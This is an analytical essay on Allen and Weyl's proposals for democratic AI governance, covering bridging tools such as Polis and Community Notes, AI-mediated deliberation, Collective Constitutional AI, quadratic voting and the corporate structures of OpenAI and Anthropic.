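Allen and Weyl want media that bring out differences of opinion and help people cooperate across them. They argue that social media platforms instead stoked polarization in pursuit of advertising revenue. They cite Polis, vTaiwan and Community Notes as early examples of the media they want. All three identify statements that people in opposing camps support, an approach researchers call bridging.

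Polis is a survey tool in which the participants write the questions. Anyone can submit a short statement, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. There is no reply button, so people can't argue under a statement. The software uses the votes to place people on a map, with those who voted alike close together. It then divides the map into groups, so nobody has to name a party or an occupation.

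For each statement, Polis estimates the share of every group that agrees and multiplies the shares. Suppose 100 people vote on ride-hailing apps, and the software finds two groups, which turn out to be 80 passengers and 20 taxi drivers:

| Statement | Passengers who agree | Drivers who agree | Everyone who agrees | Product of the group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban ride-hailing apps | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 26% | 0.09 |
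| Let anyone with a car carry paying passengers | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.095 |
| Require insurance for every paid ride | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72% | 0.56 |

An ordinary poll would rank the open market first, with 78%. Polis ranks insurance first, because the drivers' rejection of the open market makes its product close to zero. The real formula also corrects for small numbers, so a statement can't rank first just because the only three people who saw it agreed.

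This scoring protects minorities, but it also favours statements that hardly anyone could oppose. Even if people agree on insurance, somebody still has to decide whether to allow the apps at all.

vTaiwan was an attempt to connect such results to decisions. Volunteer programmers set it up with Taiwan's government in the mid-2010s. Participants gave their views through Polis, and then officials, companies and citizens worked through the results in a public meeting. Its best-known case, in 2015, was Uber. People who disagreed about the company agreed on conditions such as insurance, and the government drew on these in its new rules.

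Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, reported that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues and that about 80% had led to some government action. But officials were free to ignore it. Government use later declined, and volunteers kept the project going on a smaller scale. Allen and Weyl had noted that such systems depended on backing from the Taiwanese government and on the popularity of Audrey Tang, then its digital minister. They wanted governments to support digital spaces as they support parks and libraries, so that the spaces wouldn't depend on one minister's popularity.

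### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, volunteers can write a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Its published algorithm works out people's viewpoints from their past ratings, by fitting an equation:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

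Suppose viewpoints run from −1 to +1. If raters near +1 find a note helpful and raters near −1 don't, a high slant fits the ratings, and the note gets a low helpfulness score. If both sides find it helpful, only a high helpfulness score fits, because a slant that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. X normally shows the note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40. When only one side has rated a note, either a high slant or a high helpfulness score could explain the ratings. The algorithm then favours slant, because it penalises a large helpfulness score about five times as heavily as a large slant.

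In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post on which a note appeared with a weighted mix of similar posts without one. Once a note was visible, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only slightly more than 11%, because so much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

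The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10%. Some of the rest were surely wrong, duplicated or unnecessary. But the rule that makes notes credible also holds back accurate ones when the two sides can't agree that a correction is fair, which is most likely on the most divisive subjects. In July 2025, X began a trial that lets AI systems write notes while people continue to rate them. This could produce drafts sooner, but the notes would still need agreement from both sides to be published.

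### AI as a mediator

Allen and Weyl call these systems immature and expect GFMs to improve them. Polis compares votes without analysing the text of the statements, whereas a GFM can read what people write and draft a position for a whole group. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, with a total of 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote down their opinions, a model drafted a group statement, and the model revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

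That is a modest lead over human mediators, but a model is much cheaper. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while town halls favour people with time and confidence. A model can summarise thousands of contributions, each at little extra cost. Models can also make arguments less hostile. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the quality of the conversation improved.

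Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to build common ground. In the taxi example, a summary that reported only broad support for opening the market would be accurate about most people but leave out the drivers. Enríquez and colleagues want models to help people reflect and to organise what they write, but not to reach conclusions for them. Participants also need to be able to check a summary against the original comments and object to it, because omissions can be hard to notice in a fluent summary.

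### Engaged California

The Ash Center calls Engaged California the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States. It began after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted for and replied to each other's comments, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). More than 900 people affected by the fires took part online, according to the Miami Herald's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, and the process produced 19 recommendations. The state then used the programme to ask its employees how to improve services.

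In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened the programme to all Californians, with AI policy as the topic. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the ideas with the strongest support in the October report: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how to use AI safely. These themes are broad, and many Californians could probably have guessed them. We would learn more from seeing whether the programme finds agreement on a specific question that divides people, such as who should pay for the electricity that data centres use.

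A new law could help the programme outlast the governor who started it. CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) records that the bill became law on 19 September 2026. The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes a permanent programme in the state's Office of Data and Innovation from January 2027. Under that version, the leaders of both legislative chambers and the government operations secretary can choose topics. Outside funders may give money but may not choose topics or join the deliberation. The office must report each year on who took part, what they recommended and what happened to earlier recommendations. GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) shows that the Senate amended the bill in August, so some of these details may have changed.

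This addresses part of what went wrong in Taiwan, because the programme no longer depends on one popular politician. But in the April version the legislature still had to fund each deliberation, and the analysis mentions no duty to adopt participants' recommendations. Officials would have to report what they did with the advice, which would make ignoring it more awkward but still possible.

### Fake participants and trusted networks

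These systems depend on people taking part in good faith, and Allen and Weyl doubt that this will last as GFMs spread. Altman imagines a referendum in which AI personas posing as worried mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed workers argue across thousands of forums until a fringe position looks like common sense.

Bridging offers some protection, since a crowd of fake passengers can't outvote the drivers. But an attacker then knows which group to imitate, and the smaller that group is, the fewer fakes are needed. Suppose somebody adds 25 fake drivers to the taxi example, who all support the open market but otherwise vote as the real drivers do. Support for the open market among "drivers" rises from 2 of 20 to 27 of 45, or 60%. The product rises to 0.57, just above the 0.56 for insurance, so Polis would present the passengers' favourite policy as common ground.

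Community Notes makes this harder by requiring contributors to have a phone number and an account at least six months old, though a patient attacker can meet both requirements. The Democracy Column's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool* reports that people joined Engaged California's fire discussions by signing up with an email address and promising to be civil. That was probably enough for a small conversation about rebuilding, but it is weak protection for a statewide discussion of AI, in which large companies have billions of dollars at stake. Personhood credentials would help, but they couldn't stop real people from pasting in text that a lobbyist's chatbot had written for them.

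In the interview with Gultasli, Allen says that people are coming to see personalized feeds as unreliable and will be "thrown back on communication with their own trusted networks", which will make it harder to share trusted messages at scale. Allen is predicting this more than recommending it, though it sounds much like the retreat that the essay judged insufficient. In the same interview, Allen praises Polis, vTaiwan and algorithms that reward bridging.

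If Allen is right, though, the remedy becomes harder to carry out. Polis depends on people believing that strangers on the other side really hold the views on the screen, and that will be difficult once they trust only those they know. Deliberation can at least start in small networks, as it did in Athens. But the Athenians also met in one assembly, where members of different networks could see that the others were real.

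## Control of AI companies and public input into their models

Allen and Weyl propose better identity systems and better public discussion as defences against collapse. They also want the public to share in decisions about AI itself, to guard against singularity, in which a single will directs social life. Their case for this depends on the claims that AI development tends to concentrate power and that AI companies will let outsiders take part.

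### Why AI development might concentrate power

Allen and Weyl first made the argument about power with five co-authors. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, drew three features of mainstream AI from the stated aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory:

- **Competition with humans:** developers measure progress by whether a machine matches or beats people.
- **Autonomy:** developers count a machine as intelligent if it works without human input or oversight.
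- **Centralization:** a small group of engineers ends up controlling the money and the decisions.

Allen and Weyl argue that the first two lead to the third because of how developers measure progress. If the aim is a machine that outperforms people without human help, a developer who puts more resources into the system and involves fewer people has a better claim to have built an autonomous intelligence. Their example is GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in one year, through OpenAI, in a project with about 150 staff, or nearly $7 million per person. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that the Soviet planning agency Gosplan had about the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975.

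A preference for autonomous machines explains less of the concentration than it seems to, because ten thousand people could build a machine that then works alone. The cost of training is a simpler explanation, and the later essay relies on it more. A company can also evidently make the kind of technology Siddarth and colleagues recommend and keep all the control over it. They praise AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as the kind of AI that complements people, but DeepMind, which built it, is one of the three laboratories they criticise.

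Allen and Weyl also called the race to match human intelligence unproductive, a claim that is hard to defend now that general-purpose models do so much skilled work. Their worry about power doesn't depend on that claim, because the more useful a technology is, the more power it gives the few companies that control it.

### The Manhattan Project and labour's share of income

Allen and Weyl write that, by the time of their essay, OpenAI had a few hundred employees and tens of billions of dollars in funding, and that one training run for GPT-4 reportedly cost at least $100 million. They compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They say the project had a similar budget, adjusted for inflation, but more than a thousand times as many employees and at least a hundred times as many core scientists and engineers.

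It is an exaggeration to say that OpenAI had the Manhattan Project's budget and a thousandth of its staff. The project had about 129,000 workers in June 1944, according to Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), the US Army's history of it. A thousandth of that would be 129 employees. If OpenAI had 300, the project's workforce was 430 times as large. The project cost about $1.9 billion through 1945, according to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), or very roughly $30 billion in 2023 dollars. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had reportedly committed about $13 billion by 2023. On these figures, OpenAI had about $43 million per employee and the Manhattan Project about $230,000, a ratio of nearly 200 rather than 1,000.

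A two-hundredfold difference is still large, but headcount is a poor measure of who holds power. About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's workers were building its plants and towns, and few of them knew what the project was for. General Leslie Groves and a small circle made the decisions. OpenAI's headcount also excludes the chip makers and data-centre builders it relies on.

Allen and Weyl make a better argument when they compare the aims of the Manhattan Project and OpenAI. The project had one goal and a time limit, and the government dismantled it afterwards. OpenAI wants its technology used in most parts of the economy, with no end date. They add that even a dictator has to work through layers of officials, whereas a few engineers can change how a model treats everyone who uses it.

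They see the same concentration in the wider economy, where labour's share of national income has fallen by about 10 per cent in most rich countries since its peak in the 1970s. Siddarth and colleagues explain this using work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New technology displaces workers from some tasks and creates other tasks that need people. In the United States the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, but then displacement became the larger effect.

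The American share has fallen further since. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. This fits Allen and Weyl's prediction, but it doesn't show that AI caused the fall. The decline began decades before GFMs, and Siddarth and colleagues say the automation behind it mostly used older tools. They also blame weaker regulation and the growing market power of large firms. To isolate AI's effect, economists would have to compare industries or firms that adopted it at different times.

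### Why participation should start outside government

Allen and Weyl take their account of political change from two philosophers. John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that new technology creates new publics, groups of people affected by the same developments. Existing institutions were made for an older public and their officials hold on to power, so the new public can stay disorganised for a long time. Hannah Arendt argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that the American Revolution went better than the French partly because the colonists had already practised local self-government and regarded it as legitimate.

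Allen and Weyl conclude that new forms of democracy should grow outside formal politics, or at its edges, until they are ready to replace failing institutions. They expect cities to adopt them before national governments do. The AI companies are another natural starting point, because existing institutions have the least control over them. Allen and Weyl recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried and failed to get public backing for the company before turning to private investors.

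In the longer run, Allen and Weyl imagine models that consult very large numbers of people and act as "interactive advisers" on public questions. They also consider the philosopher Bruno Latour's "parliament of things", in which a model might represent an ecosystem. They leave open whether such advisers should recommend decisions, and how many people would have to take part before a government acted on the results.

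The analogy with colonial America has a weakness. New England's town meetings set local taxes and chose local officials, so they gave colonists practice in using power, while people who answer an AI company's questions only get practice in giving advice. They may learn to deliberate well but still have no governing institution to take over later.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic, which ran the experiment that Allen and Weyl cite as an example, trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, or constitution. Developers use many such choices to train the final model. Anthropic's employees had put together Claude's constitution, and in 2023 the company and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public to write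 another.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis to propose rules and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't carry out, which left 275.
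4. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across the two opinion groups that Polis found, and stopped when they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one public and one Anthropic's.

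The cut-off in the fourth step was a Polis score of about 0.72. Polis multiplies the two groups' levels of support, so a statement needed about 85% in both, or more in one to make up for less in the other. This is a much higher bar than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The cut-off protects each opinion group from the other, but not a minority that is spread across both, as disabled people might be.

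The high threshold also excluded the hardest questions. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model will face that conflict even if its constitution doesn't address it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving trade-offs between principles to the model. The moderators also removed a rule that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do so. Some AI agents can now send email, so whether they should report it has become a real choice.

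About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, and the other declined to answer.

### Did public input reduce bias against disabled people?

Allen and Weyl write that the experiment greatly reduced Claude's bias against people with disabilities. The researchers measured bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might describe a disabled and a non-disabled person and ask which of them was incompetent. A biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype, when the correct answer is that there is no way to tell.

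The public model showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions tested, with one of the larger improvements on disability. But *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the results, calls the overall difference in bias "clear but small". The essay is right that bias decreased, but "greatly" is hard to justify. Both models were also experimental, and neither was the Claude that people were using. On three of the nine dimensions, the public model was no less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had already released, although that comparison is less reliable because the two models differed in other ways.

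Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement, but they didn't test this by training a model without that principle. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. Anthropic also says it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

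Otherwise the two models were very similar. They scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in helpfulness. So public input barely reduced the model's ability, which removes one excuse for not seeking it. Anthropic thanks both Allen and Weyl for their guidance on this work.

### Counting how much people care

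Huang and colleagues gave every principle the same weight, although participants surely cared about some more than others. Allen and Weyl thought OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme might improve on this. In 2023, the programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI. They report that it included tests of quadratic voting, which Weyl helped develop.

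In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits to spend across several questions, and votes on any one question cost the square of their number. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Suppose 50 people, with 25 credits each, decide whether a chatbot should describe every image in words. Ten are blind and care a great deal, so each spends all 25 credits on five votes in favour. The other 40 find the descriptions slightly annoying, and each spends 1 credit on a vote against. The rule would lose an ordinary vote by 40 to 10, but it passes the quadratic vote by 50 to 40. The blind participants then have no credits left for the other questions.

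The squares matter because each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last (1, then 3, 5, 7 and 9). People therefore stop buying votes on a question when the next one is worth less to them than the credits it takes, and the number they buy roughly reflects how much they care. If every vote took 1 credit, most people would spend all their credits on their favourite question.

Quadratic voting is also more vulnerable to fake accounts. Someone who wants 25 votes on one question would need 625 credits with one account, but only 25 credits by casting one vote from each of 25 accounts. It therefore depends on the identity systems that Allen and Weyl want to build to guard against collapse.

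### What the companies did with the advice

Some public input did reach Claude. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respecting disability rights from this experiment to the constitution. That is more than many consultations achieve, but the company chose which principle to take. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer document, written mainly by its own staff.

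After its grants, OpenAI formed a team to work on public input. In August 2025 the company published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It made some of the changes that participants favoured, and postponed or rejected others. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) states that models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

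In both cases the company decided what to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Participants could say how a model should talk to people, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one, when to release it or which governments should have it. Huang and colleagues warn that their method doesn't cover such decisions and could distract from them.

Allen and Weyl made this objection more sharply in earlier work with Siddarth and colleagues. They wrote that ethical reforms could do harm if they made mainstream AI look legitimate, and compared such reforms to making the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France more diverse, which would not have made aristocracy just. Consulting a thousand people could be a reform of this kind if the company still makes every decision itself.

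Allen and Weyl could reply that somebody has to invent a method before a law can require it. The experiment showed that ordinary people can write a usable constitution in a short time. But Anthropic doubts that its team could have trained the model without close help from the people who invented the method. A public body doing the same would need either its own experts or a legal right to help from the company's experts.

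### Are the leading companies driven by profit?

Allen and Weyl expected cooperation partly because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic weren't driven simply by profit. Both companies had unusual legal structures and, Allen and Weyl thought, cared about legitimacy. This view of the companies was already in doubt when the essay appeared. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors.

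In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It also removed the limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and it set up a trust with no financial stake to choose a majority of its directors. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that this was the largest initial public offering on record and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

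Neither change proves that profit now decides everything. Anthropic's public dispute with the US Department of War over limits on surveillance suggests that it will risk some business for a principle. But investors who paid $81 billion will expect a return, and the public has little power to enforce the companies' stated purposes. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. Selling shares spreads ownership more widely, but it doesn't give people the equal say they have as citizens, because shareholders vote according to how much they own. The essay's hope was a reasonable description of some people's motives in 2023, but a weak safeguard, because motives can change and the public can't hold anyone to them.

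### From public input to breaking up companies

Allen was already working on stronger remedies. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), which appeared as a preprint in the same month as the essay and in a journal in 2025, starts from what Allen calls power-sharing liberalism. On this view, to live well people need protection from interference, a share in governing their communities, and a place in the economy that gives them some power. Technology policy should therefore promote these things as well as prevent harm.

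The paper proposes a much larger role for government than the essay does. A new regulator would license laboratories that develop models with new capabilities and set conditions for releasing those models. Governments would pay for their own computing power so that they could test models independently. They would also use antitrust law and agree internationally not to allow unregulated open-source releases. Allen and colleagues note that OpenAI's board had struggled to serve "two masters", its mission and its investors. They suggest adding members of the public to company boards or regularly using citizens' assemblies. They also suggest giving tax credits or research money to companies that let the public help design their products.

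Much of this is what the essay calls containment, and it has the weakness the essay identified, because a licence could protect the large companies it restrains. Anti-monopoly law might offset that, but Allen and colleagues don't explain how it would work with licensing. Public board members would be a bigger advance on the Anthropic experiment, because they could vote on what to build and when to release it. Much would depend on who chose them and whether investors could outvote them.

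In the 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen went further, saying "I do think we need another era of trust-busting". She compared the technology companies to the monopolies that American governments broke up in the early twentieth century, and to the East India Company, which outgrew the British state's control. She also welcomed Europe's efforts to build up its own technology companies. The interview differs in emphasis from the essay, which was wary of promoting competition.

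If a government breaks up AI companies, separating laboratories from the cloud companies that finance them and rent them computers would do more about the chokepoints that worry Allen and Weyl than splitting one laboratory into two. Both new laboratories would face the same enormous training costs as the original, and they might soon merge or fail.

Allen's second proposal is a bill of rights against the powers of AI. It would spell out how existing rights, such as freedom of association and protection from unreasonable searches, apply when AI makes surveillance cheap. Citizens could enforce it in court, unlike a company's constitution for its model.

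Even so, Allen told Gultasli that asking which rule would restrain a technology company is "operating at the wrong level". She argued that the United States first has to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because people allied with the companies now hold power. Once voters regain that power, they can choose the rules. Allen points to Europe's data protection law and AI Act as evidence that democracies can regulate technology when their politics work. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

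Putting political reform first makes sense if companies can block or weaken any rule they dislike. But the legislators who would have to change campaign finance benefit from the current system, and AI companies will keep growing while reformers try to persuade those legislators. A state could require public members on the boards of companies that want its contracts, or a court could apply existing privacy rights to AI surveillance, without waiting for Congress to reform itself.
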